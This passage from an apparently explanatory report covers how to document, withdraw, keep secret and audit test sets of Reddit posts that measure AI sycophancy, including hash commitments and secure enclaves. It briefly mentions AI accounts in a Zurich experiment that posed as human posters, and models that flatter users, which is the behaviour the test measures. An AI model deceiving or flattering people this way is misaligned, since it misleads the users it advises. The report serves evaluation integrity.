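To compare models across versions, she should recalculate the old model's score on the surviving posts. If she kept a mark for each item, she can do this without running the model again, which is useful when the company has withdrawn it. In the example, she removes 400 marks from the file and gets 40%, which she can fairly compare with the new model's 41%.

Before she erases those 400 marks, she can record their total, 240 failures in 400 posts. The total identifies nobody and lets later readers recover the original 42%. Without it, a reader who knew only the score on the remaining posts could only place the original rate between 36% (if the model had passed on every deleted post) and 46% (if it had failed on all of them).

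To compare models tested at different times, she can score them all on the posts that every model answered. Zubiaga describes this as common practice in research competitions that distribute tweets by ID, where the organisers check which tweets are still available at the end and score everyone on those.

This makes the comparison fair, but the common subset keeps shrinking. If 10% of the remaining posts are deleted each year, 4,000 posts become about 2,360 after five years, and the margin of error on a 40% score grows from about 1.5 points to 2. More importantly, the remaining posts become less and less representative of what people bring to the forum. She should therefore use the common subset to rank models, and a recent, complete set to estimate how often a model fails.

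#### Publishing IDs or replacing posts

If a researcher publishes post IDs instead of text, an author's deletion takes effect for everyone who downloads the set afterwards. However, two laboratories that fetch the posts six months apart will get different tests, and both need Reddit's approval to fetch them. The researcher should publish the community labels with the IDs, because votes, and therefore the top comment, can change. Authors can also edit their posts, and an addition such as "Edit: you're right, I've apologised" reveals the answer. A short code computed from each original text would show whether it had changed.

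Replacing deleted posts keeps the test set at full size. A researcher who has to remove 400 posts might choose 400 new ones with the same mix of topics, lengths, verdicts and levels of agreement among commenters. She has to record those features before she erases the originals.

Matching on such features may not restore the difficulty. If the old model fails on only half of the replacements, its score on the new version is (1,440 + 200)/4,000, or 41%, instead of 42%. She can check for this by running at least one old model on both versions and reporting the difference. Each replacement also takes as much work as an original item, because it needs permission, a label and a check for sensitive details. Replacements are newer, so fewer models will have been trained on them. Having a model paraphrase a deleted post would take less work, but it would keep the man's story in use after he had withdrawn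 it.

#### Whether to keep a sealed copy

A sealed copy of the original set, opened only in a dispute, would settle accusations that a tester had dropped inconvenient items or misread the answers. Luccioni and colleagues recommend something similar for withdrawn datasets, which may still be needed for study or as legal evidence. They say the creators should store the data securely and specify in advance who may see it.

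Keeping individually deleted Reddit posts conflicts with the ban on storing local copies, even if the file is locked. A better default is to seal only the posts that are still online and keep totals for the rest. A tester can publish a commitment to each version so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, but she can't reconstruct an erased post from the commitment. Some disputes about old scores will therefore be impossible to settle, which seems an acceptable loss for a sycophancy score. If a regulator had relied on the result, or a lawsuit was under way, there would be a stronger case for keeping the text for a limited time, with legal advice.

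### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Sometimes a tester has to withdraw the whole set because too many people object or because she should never have published it. The history of face datasets suggests that withdrawal works badly once others have copies.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied two collections that their creators took down in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. DukeMTMC contained surveillance-style video from the Duke University campus, and MS-Celeb-1M contained web photographs of people. The researchers sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each collection or its offshoots, and found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in papers from 2020. If the sample was typical, the totals for that year were around 365 and 270.

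Most of this use involved derivatives, such as cropped or relabelled versions that other researchers had made. Two derivatives of DukeMTMC and five of MS-Celeb-1M were still available, and 20 public code repositories offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The original MS-Celeb-1M files were also still circulating. Luccioni and colleagues report that someone uploaded them to a file-sharing site within two months of the withdrawal.

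Poor communication made things worse. Microsoft, which created MS-Celeb-1M, told a newspaper that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". The licence disappeared with the website, so later users could no longer see that it prohibited redistribution. But a clear notice isn't enough either. The Tiny Images collection contained slurs as labels. Its creators explained publicly why they were withdrawing it and asked people to delete their copies, but it stayed in circulation.

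A 2026 case looks similar. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that the data-sharing site Kaggle took down a dataset after a journal complained about the use of its images. Journals had retracted several papers based on this and other questionable Kaggle datasets, but more such papers had since appeared.

A published set of forum posts would probably behave the same way. Its retold stories, translations and subsets are derivatives too, and each may contain the piano thread. This is a strong reason to publish IDs instead of text.

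### Retiring a test set

Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone who withdraws a dataset should file a report with six parts: the reasons, a plan for carrying out the withdrawal and limiting its side effects, a way to appeal, a timeline, rules for later access, and a check by conferences that new papers don't use the data. The report would be kept in a central repository under a permanent identifier, so people could still find it if the creators' website disappeared.

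San Joaquin and colleagues adapt this scheme to tests. They allow for partial retirement, in which the creators remove faulty items and explain how to interpret earlier scores. They also argue that tests are cheaper and faster to retire than training data, because developers can run a replacement test on existing models immediately, whereas new training data is useful only after someone trains a model on it.

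San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a test set. Heavy deletion is not among them, though they call the list incomplete, and they set no thresholds. The formula above can provide a rough threshold. After five years of losing 10% a year, a set has lost 41% of its posts. If models fail 20 points more often on the lost posts than on the survivors, the measured failure rate is about 8 points too low. A tester who wants to detect differences of 2 or 3 points between models and the people they will advise should replace the set long before then.

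Enforcing a withdrawal depends mostly on publication. A conference can reject a paper that uses a withdrawn set, and San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office could list retired tests and require companies to update their published model documentation. Neither measure is likely to affect a laboratory that downloaded the set before its withdrawal and uses it only for internal decisions.

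## Recording where the test data came from

A tester who wants to erase a deleted post, or find out which terms covered it, has to know how she got it. Researchers have designed several standard forms for recording this. Most were written for datasets in general, so she must choose the questions that matter for a test set.

### Datasheets, Data Cards and forms for benchmarks

The best-known form is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Several of their questions bear directly on forum posts:

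- Did the makers collect the data from the people concerned, or from somewhere else, such as a website?
- When did they collect it, and when did people create it?
- Did they notify those people, and in what words?
- Did those people consent, and can they change their minds?
- Do any outside sources carry restrictions that would bind a future user?

Asking for both the posting date and the download date is useful because someone may download a 2019 argument in 2024, under terms that didn't exist when its author posted it.

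Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions. A datasheet describes a whole dataset, so it can record that a team took 2,000 posts from Reddit without recording what happened to any one of them. People can also fill it in badly. In the datasheet for *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese test of ethical understanding, the answer to the questions about notice, consent and withdrawal is "N/A". That may be correct, but without a reason, a reader can't tell whether the team had nobody to ask or didn't ask.

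Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, developed a format at Google with a template of 31 topics, including upstream sources, collection and annotation. Participants in their studies wanted to know what a dataset's makers didn't know, and whether missing information was unknown or secret. A test set's record needs the same distinction. (Pushkarna and colleagues also asked 30 experts for examples of good documentation. The experts couldn't think of any, but quickly came up with bad ones.)

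Other researchers have designed forms specifically for benchmarks. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, with up to 15 points for each. A benchmark earns points if its makers document how they collected the data and specify a licence. The paper's summary of the documentation criteria does not mention consent.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) gives consent its own field, separate from the licence. Its sample card for RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce toxic text, lists the source as "OpenWebText Corpus, Reddit". The consent field reads "Data from public sources", which describes where the makers found the text but not whether anyone agreed to its use. Sokol and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to draft 100 cards from the benchmarks' papers. This saves work, but a model can't extract a consent decision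 that the paper doesn't report.

### Croissant and the NeurIPS rules

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks and data standards. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires each description to include, among other things, a licence, a creator and a publication date. It also recommends a standard vocabulary for recording provenance. Dataset makers can attach provenance information to a whole dataset, one file or a single value, such as the verdict on one post.

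Dataset makers can also state conditions of use in Croissant, but this is optional and mistakes are easy to make. In the specification, MLCommons describes one example as permitting general research for non-commercial purposes, but the example's code permits health and medical research instead. A program that enforced the code would block a sycophancy test that the description allows.

MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for responsible AI, adds fields for the collection method, the start and end dates of collection, the raw source and any sensitive information, but none for consent.

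MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata. This is weak evidence that the datasets' makers have documented where the data came from, because sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the basic metadata automatically and leave the makers to add the responsible-AI fields.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made some of those fields compulsory in 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset submission without them. Under the hosting guidelines of NeurIPS, leaving them out can be grounds for rejection. Authors must provide a licence and eight further items:

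- the data's limitations
- its biases
- any personal or sensitive information
- the uses for which it is valid
- its likely social impact
- whether it includes synthetic data
- the datasets it derives from
- how people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled it

The requirement closest to recording consent is in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form whose instructions tell authors to document "the legal and ethical basis" for including sensitive information. The instructions also warn that users' posts may contain personal disclosures. However, authors only have to give a web address for each parent dataset, and stating its licence is optional. Authors who introduce no new data are exempt from the Croissant rules.

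NeurIPS also requires authors to make accepted datasets public, which is awkward for a tester who keeps the posts private to protect the people in them. NeurIPS (2026) allows restricted access only when the public good requires it, and gives sensitive medical data as an example. She could argue that stories of family breakdown deserve the same treatment, but the reviewers may not agree.

### Permission and licences

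A dataset's licence sets out what later users may do with it, but the permission given by the people in it can be much more specific. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a consent form from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running medical study, with separate boxes for taking part in the examination, use of the resulting data, genetic research, sharing with outsiders and hearing about findings. Participants could accept some and refuse others. Labelling a dataset "CC BY 4.0", a common open licence, doesn't record those choices.

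Datasheets and BenchmarkCards cover permission separately from the licence, but using them is voluntary. NeurIPS can reject a paper over its documentation, but of the two it requires only the licence. The AI Act requires developers to document where some test data came from, but not specifically whether forum users agreed to the use of their posts.

### What audits have found

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, scored the documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of images with text. All 16 received full marks for identifying who produced the content, but the standard was fairly low, since documented origins such as Wikipedia or Reddit counted. Only nine gave any information about annotators. Six mentioned metadata, such as web addresses, that would help a reader trace the content, and five of those supplied it in a form others could inspect. Nayeem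 and Rafiei did not score consent or licences.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) covers how researchers ran their tests rather than where they got the data. On a disclosure scale from 0 to 1, AI agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. The sample is small, but it suggests documentation has not improved as tests have become more complicated.

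Nobody seems to have audited how laboratories record the origins of their test data in system cards. OpenAI's brief account of its r/ChangeMyView posts would do badly in such an audit, though it would probably get some credit on Nayeem and Rafiei's measure of sources because it names the forum.

### ELEPHANT's chain of sources

A test set can credit its sources properly and still give later users little information about individual posts. For *Social Sycophancy* (2025), the first version of the *ELEPHANT* paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 2,000 YTA posts and 2,000 NTA posts from two earlier collections. O'Brien released one in *AITA for making this?* on February 17, 2020, and the other came from a 2024 paper by Vijjini and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues then fetched each post's top comment through Reddit's programming interface. Later users of the published files, such as Klem and Peters,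 are at least three steps away from the people who wrote the posts.

The terms people posted under are the first thing to get lost, because a file of posts doesn't include them. People wrote the posts in O'Brien's collection under a User Agreement that predates Reddit's AI licensing deals and its 2024 content policy. Someone who uses the collection later may assume that today's terms applied.

When someone adds new material to an old collection, a single collection date for the whole set hides the gap between the two. Cheng and colleagues probably fetched the comments in 2024 or 2025, so a story from O'Brien's collection may have been collected four or more years before its label. If the top commenter had deleted the comment by then, the label could come from somebody else.

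Deletions are harder to see, because fetching a post's top comment won't necessarily reveal them, but a tester can check the post's status through the same interface at the same time. Reagle's figures suggest that the share of r/AmITheAsshole posts still up falls from 57% after about five months to 54% after four years, so about 5% of the posts that outlast the first months disappear later (1 − 54/57). In a set of 2,000 such posts, that would be about 105 stories that their authors had withdrawn.

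Notifying authors also gets harder each time the data passes to another team. A collector may sensibly remove usernames to protect people, but then later teams can't contact them unless the collector kept the post IDs. Each team may also assume that an earlier one notified the authors.

A tester who inherits posts can recover some of this information by matching them to the original threads. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) recommends matching each item by its content instead of trusting a filename or identifier, then confirming that the evidence for the label appears in the source. It also recommends trying the checking program on known good items first, and reporting failed items separately from those that nobody could check. For the piano post, the tester would compare the stored story with the live thread and confirm that the "YTA" came from that thread.

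Even a published description can be wrong. The page for *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020), an academic collection of r/ChangeMyView threads, gives 2005 as the subreddit's founding year, but r/ChangeMyView opened in 2013, and 2005 is when Reddit began. The collection also includes posts that the threads' participants made elsewhere on Reddit and personality features that software derived from their writing. A tester who uses only the arguments should record that she left those files out.

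### Open licences on other people's posts

Suppose a collector puts 2,000 Reddit posts online under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt a work if they give credit. She can license only what she owns, which might include her code, her annotations and perhaps her selection of posts. Her license doesn't cover the story written by the man with the piano, because he licensed it to Reddit and not to her.

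If the dataset's compiler relied on fair use or the EU's research exception, the law excused her own copying but gave her no rights to pass on. The next user needs their own permission or exception, whatever licence appears on the download page. In the United States, believing the licence was valid is not a defence to infringement, though it may reduce damages.

The dataset card for the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark lists its licence as Apache-2.0, a software licence. The makers can apply that licence to their own code, but they took the prompts from web pages that other people wrote.

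Mandatory licence fields may encourage this mistake. A maker who has no right to license the posts still has to enter something, and Croissant recommends choosing a known licence from a standard list. But the field accepts more than one entry, including a link to a custom statement, so she can put an open licence on her code and state that she offers none for the posts.

Valid licences also carry restrictions. The NeurIPS instructions note that anything derived from a source that allows only non-commercial use must have the same restriction. Stack Overflow posts are simpler to document because their authors applied an open licence themselves, though the licence doesn't resolve privacy concerns for anyone the posts mention.

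### Checking that a post is genuine

Even if a tester records exactly where a post came from, the post may be fake. For example, if she collects winning arguments from r/ChangeMyView as samples of human writing, she may include some by the AI accounts in the University of Zurich's experiment there. She can avoid this by skipping the months of the experiment or excluding the accounts listed in the moderators' archive.

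Fake posts and fake comments cause different problems. If a model wrote the piano story, people's verdict on it may be sincere, but the item no longer shows how a person describes his own quarrel. If a model wrote the top comment, the votes may still reflect what people thought, but *ELEPHANT* would be comparing models' answers with a model's comment instead of a person's. Stories that people invent to enrage readers probably attract near-unanimous verdicts, which models match more often, so they make a model look better than it is.

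A few machine-written arguments in a supposedly human set barely affect a score. Suppose a model's arguments beat 85% of human arguments but only 50% of machine-written ones. If 5% of the supposedly human arguments came from machines, the measured figure would be about 83% (0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 50). If 30% did, it would be 74.5%.

Software that detects machine-written posts is a poor filter on its own. Suppose models wrote 200 of 2,000 posts, and a detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. It flags 160 machine-written posts and 90 human ones. If the tester removes all 250, more than a third of the posts she discards are human, and 40 machine-written posts remain in the data.

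Using only posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would exclude nearly all machine-written ones, but current models have probably trained on those older posts. Recent posts reduce the risk of contamination but are more likely to be machine-written.

An account's history can show that its posts give contradictory accounts of the poster's life, but reading it is intrusive, and a new account proves little on a forum where throwaways are normal. It is better to wait before collecting posts. Reddit soon caught most of the Zurich accounts, so a tester who collects posts six weeks after they appear benefits from checks that Reddit and the moderators have already made. She can also ask moderators about suspicious accounts and search for copies of older stories. If she still can't tell who wrote a post, she should record its authorship as unknown.

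### A sample record

This record is for an invented sycophancy test at a university.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | 2,000 posts that users published on r/AmITheAsshole between June 1 and July 31, 2026 |
| Collection date | September 14–18, 2026, at least six weeks after each post appeared |
| Access route | Reddit's programming interface. Reddit's written approval of August 3 covers non-commercial testing and sending posts to three named companies, but not training |
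| Opt-out status | The team saved robots.txt on September 14. It blocked general crawling and did not address testing. The team relied on Reddit's approval |
| Terms version | User Agreement and Responsible Builder Policy in force on September 14, with copies on file |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 for the code and this record; none offered for the posts |
| Consent decision | The ethics board considered the project exempt. Moderators agreed on August 20. The team posted a notice on August 24, and 14 authors opted out. It sought individual consent only for the three posts it printed, and did not contact people whom the posts describe |
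| Selection | From 3,090 posts, the team removed the 14 opt-outs, 90 suspected fakes or copies, and 400 posts by minors, by people in crisis or about somebody's health or sex life. It drew 2,000 at random from the other 2,586 and erased the rest |
| Authenticity | The team consulted moderators and searched for copies. Authorship of the remaining posts is unconfirmed |
| Changes made | The team removed usernames, links and later edits that revealed the verdict, replaced place names in 212 posts, and added an instruction to answer YTA or NTA. No model rewrote any post |
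| Label rule | The verdict in the top-voted comment on the day of collection. The team stored the share of commenters who agreed, but not the comment's text |
| Deletion policy | The team checks every post weekly, erases deleted text within seven days, keeps only totals, and issues a new version each quarter |
| Known exposure | The threads are public and available to Reddit's licensees. The team sent the posts to three companies on October 5–9 under contracts that forbid training, and has not published the test file. Assume that any model with a training cutoff after May 2026 may have seen some of the threads |

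The team also needs a private list with an entry for each post, because authors delete posts individually. The entry for the piano post might give its Reddit ID, the dates it was published (June 9) and collected (September 15), its verdict (YTA, with 91% agreement), the one place name that was replaced, and the date the team last checked that it was still online (November 30). Anyone who later receives the set should get the record with it and add their own changes without overwriting earlier entries.

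## Keeping a test set secret and still open to audit

The invented university team behind the sample record keeps its 2,000 posts private, so outsiders have to trust that the record is true. To give them evidence, the team has to let somebody check the posts without making them public.

### What secrecy protects

MLCommons published all 43,090 prompts in version 0.5 of its AI safety benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains why later versions would probably not be fully open. Developers might train models on the prompts by accident or tune for them on purpose, and the models could then score well despite serious faults. The paper also warns that people may trust a hidden test less and that other researchers may learn less from it.

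Secrecy causes further problems for a test built from forum posts. Outsiders can't check whether the community labels are right or whether the tester had permission. Wang could audit *ELEPHANT*'s retold stories only because Cheng and colleagues had published them. The man with the piano also can't object, because he doesn't know that his story is in the set.

Secrecy protects a test built from forum posts less than one built from newly written questions. A developer that trains on the whole of r/AmITheAsshole has trained on every test item drawn from it, usually with the verdict, even without knowing which posts the tester chose. In *AILuminate*, which presents version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) list public sources as a failure mode for this reason and report that they avoided using them.

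Secrecy still prevents a developer from giving the chosen posts special treatment. A developer that knows the 2,000 items can repeat them many times in training or correct the model's answers to them by hand. If it knows only that they come from a forum with two million posts, each post it works on has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the test. Secrecy also protects whatever the tester has added, such as retold stories and grading instructions. A tester who keeps the choice of old posts secret therefore has decent protection against deliberate cheating but very little against ordinary contamination, and still needs recent posts to guard against the latter.

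### How testers limit access

*ELEPHANT* is fully public, while OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView test is at the other extreme, closed to everyone outside the company.

AILuminate falls between these. MLCommons drew its 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official prompts at random from the same pool. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the details of the grading models confidential. It also holds prompts in reserve to rotate in, and watches for signs that models have adapted to the old ones. If the public tenth is also a random draw, it is good evidence of what the hidden prompts are like.

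A forum test can't copy this scheme directly, because publishing a sample would expose the people in it. AILuminate avoids this problem because MLCommons paid companies to write its prompts. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use prompts recorded from real, unknowing users, partly for privacy reasons. A forum tester could publish a few posts whose writers have agreed, though those posts may not be typical of the rest.

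Secrecy is weakest when the test runs, because testers normally send each prompt to the company whose model they are testing. Ghosh and colleagues list this as another failure mode. MLCommons also relies on rules, and a developer that breaks them can be permanently banned from the benchmark.

An outside custodian can hold the test set instead. *TRUCE* (2024) describes one arrangement in which a trusted third party receives both the model and the test and runs the model on the test. A custodian of forum posts could also keep the permission records and answer questions from the posts' authors. But the custodian would see the model, the test set and any permission records it keeps, and someone would have to pay it.

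#### Controlled access to posts about suicide

For very sensitive posts, testers can approve other researchers' access one at a time. The University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* contains posts from across Reddit by 11,129 people who posted on r/SuicideWatch and as many who did not. The university replaced usernames with codes and used software to remove identifying details. Its ethics board classed the project as exempt, but the university and the American Association of Suicidology set up a further check on access. Applicants need approval from their own ethics board, and three members of a five-person committee review each request.

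This lets qualified outsiders examine the posts and the labels without putting either online. However, the governance plan gives no role to the people who wrote the posts.

Access conditions can also rule out the models that most need testing. *Integrating Supervised Extractive and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization* (2024) reports receiving such posts under a signed agreement and using only downloadable models to keep the data confidential. *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data* (2025) also reports using only open models, and deleting the data when the task was over. People in crisis mostly talk to commercial chatbots, which testers can't download. *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (2023) did test ChatGPT on the Maryland data, which presumably meant sending posts to the company that runs the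 model.

*Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a plan to publish only post IDs and labels for Reddit posts about life events and symptoms. This is a poor compromise for such material, because anyone who looked up a post could learn which symptoms the researchers had attributed to its author.

### FrontierMath and undisclosed access

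The best-known dispute over a private test set concerns FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while other leading models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch published a new version of its paper the same day, with a note thanking OpenAI for its support.

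A contractor then complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Some commenters thought that contributors had meant to help the world track dangerous progress but had instead given one company a goal to work toward.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

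Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. He described the withheld set as an existing safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. But a company can gain from access without training on anything, as several commenters pointed out, by scoring many versions of a model and keeping the best. Suppose a developer has 27 versions that all flatter users on 40% of posts. On a test of 2,000 posts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 27 rates will typically be about 2 points too low, so the developer can report 38% without having improved anything. (The gain would be smaller in practice, because all the versions answer the same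 posts.)

Calling a test set private is therefore uninformative without a list of who has access. The list should include funders and owners, and contributors should see the list before they add their work to the set. Forum users are in a worse position than the mathematicians, who at least knew they were writing for a test and were paid.

FrontierMath also shows how long errors can survive in a private set. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Only twelve of the problems are public, so few outsiders could have found mistakes in the others. Secrecy may not have caused the errors, though, since research mathematics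 is hard to check. Epoch now states on the same page that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Committing to a secret set

A *commitment* is a short published code that fixes a secret set's contents, so that others can detect later changes. To make one, a tester uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a code of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same code, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The simplest version works like this:

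1. The tester finishes the set and computes its hash before she tests any model.
2. She publishes the hash, with the date, somewhere she can't edit it later.
3. She runs the test and publishes the scores.
4. An auditor, meaning an outside party who may inspect the set without publishing it, receives the file, computes the hash again and compares the two.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests that companies could share the hash of a private benchmark to show progress on it without ever releasing it.

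With one hash for the whole file, the auditor needs every post to check any of them. The tester could publish a separate hash for each post, but that would reveal which posts are in the set. The piano post is on Reddit, so an attacker can download the forum's posts, hash each one and look for matches. An ordinary laptop could do this for two million posts in about a minute. If the tester has removed usernames or trimmed the text, the attacker can try the likely variations. Hashes of Reddit's post IDs have the same weakness.

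The solution is to add a secret random value to each item before hashing it:

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is item i, including its label and its entry in the permission records, rᵢ is a random 128-bit number, ‖ joins the two end to end, H is the hash function and cᵢ is the resulting code. Someone who suspects that the piano post is in the set now has to guess its random number too. Trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years.

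Each item needs its own random value. If the tester used one value for the whole set, an auditor who received it to check a single post could test every other post on the forum against the published codes.

Separate random values also help with deletions. When the man deletes his thread, the tester erases both the text and its random value. His code stays in place so that the auditor can still check the other posts. Without the random value, even someone with an old copy of the thread can no longer show that the code was his.

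A commitment doesn't show that the tester had permission, that the labels are right or that a published score came from this set. She could also commit to ten sets and later mention only the one with the most convenient result. To prevent that, she should enter every commitment in a public log under the project's name before the first test.

#### Checking one post with a hash tree

A hash tree combines all the codes into one. Suppose there are only four posts, with codes c₁ to c₄. The tester hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

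h₁₂ = H(c₁ ‖ c₂), h₃₄ = H(c₃ ‖ c₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The tester publishes only the root and the number of items. To check the third post, the auditor needs the post, its random value, c₄ and h₁₂. The auditor uses these to compute c₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. If the tester had swapped the post for another, the two would not match. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the other three posts.

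The method scales well. A tree for 2,000 posts has 11 levels of hashing, because 2¹¹ is 2,048 and the tester can fill the spare places with blanks. Checking one post takes 11 extra codes, or 352 bytes.

### What a clean sample proves

The auditor should choose the sample at random after the tester has published the root. If the tester could choose or predict the sample, she could make sure that only those posts were in order.

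Suppose the auditor checks 300 items for permission failures and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is roughly (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/n, where n is the sample size, so a clean sample of 60 would give only about 5%. In a set of 2,000, a sample of 300 is large enough to improve the result slightly, to at most 18 failures, or 0.9%. A single failure in the sample would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

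A random sample of 300 posts gives an auditor good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. If a set of about 2,000 posts contains just one by a child, the sample will miss it 85% of the time. The auditor should therefore check every post that mentions a young age, a health problem or violence, and sample the rest.

The tester and the auditor also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, such as a post whose author opted out, or one still on file weeks after its author deleted it. Some failures affect every post, so the auditor doesn't need a sample to find them. For example, if Reddit's approval doesn't cover sending posts to model companies, all 2,000 posts have that problem.

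### Testing inside secure hardware

A secure enclave might keep a model company from reading the posts during the test, which a commitment doesn't do. An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software running in the enclave. The tester and the company both check that hash against the program they agreed on. Then the tester sends in the posts and the company sends in the model, both encrypted. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

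In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and AILuminate prompts from the reserve set, which no model had processed. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, controlled the encryption of the prompts and graded the answers. An earlier trial by OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data.

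Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%, citing a 2023 figure from Nvidia, which makes the chips. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. Google could not replace all of its proprietary code in time, so AVERI accepted some that nobody outside Google could inspect. The test ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google, the company the prompts were supposed to stay hidden from. A test on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

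An enclave can also tie a score to a particular test set. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the chip signs a statement that links hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and the statement goes into a public log. The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor without an enclave. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave.) Compression lowered the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an audit of the compressed model is only a rough guide to the original.

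Even with that overhead, a small test is affordable. If each post and its answer total 1,000 tokens, running 2,000 posts would cost $116. This would take more than 12 days at the prototype's speed, but graphics processors with enclaves should shorten that considerably.

The hardware's protection could still fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, and anyone who broke into one could read the posts. When the posts are stories about suicide, that is a real risk, but probably a smaller one than sending them to a company in readable form. Enclaves might therefore let committees like Maryland's approve tests of commercial chatbots.

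### Proving the answers with cryptography

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model gave a particular answer, without anyone having to trust a chip. The company first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. It then supplies a proof with each answer, showing that the committed model produced it. The auditor can check this proof without running the model.

*DiFR* (2025) called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. A year later, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. If each post needs one proof of this size, a test of 2,000 posts would cost $128 and take about 51 hours.

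Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's preferred next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The proofs would be of little use unless the company tested and deployed that version. They also reveal a little about the model's parameters, and someone with about 20,000 proofs could reconstruct the model, so Sable is suitable only for models whose parameters are already public.

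Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the model's parameters hidden. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens per second on one processor, in passages of 1,024 tokens, so 2,000 passages would take about five hours. By default, each proof checks only the model's top choice for the next token, which is too little for a page of advice but close to enough for a test that accepts only YTA or NTA. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adapts the approach to models that companies offer through APIs.

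Faster methods check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the model's internal values with a hash tree, then reveals a few of them for inspection. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof. The proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and an auditor who inspects only a few values may miss a small amount of cheating.

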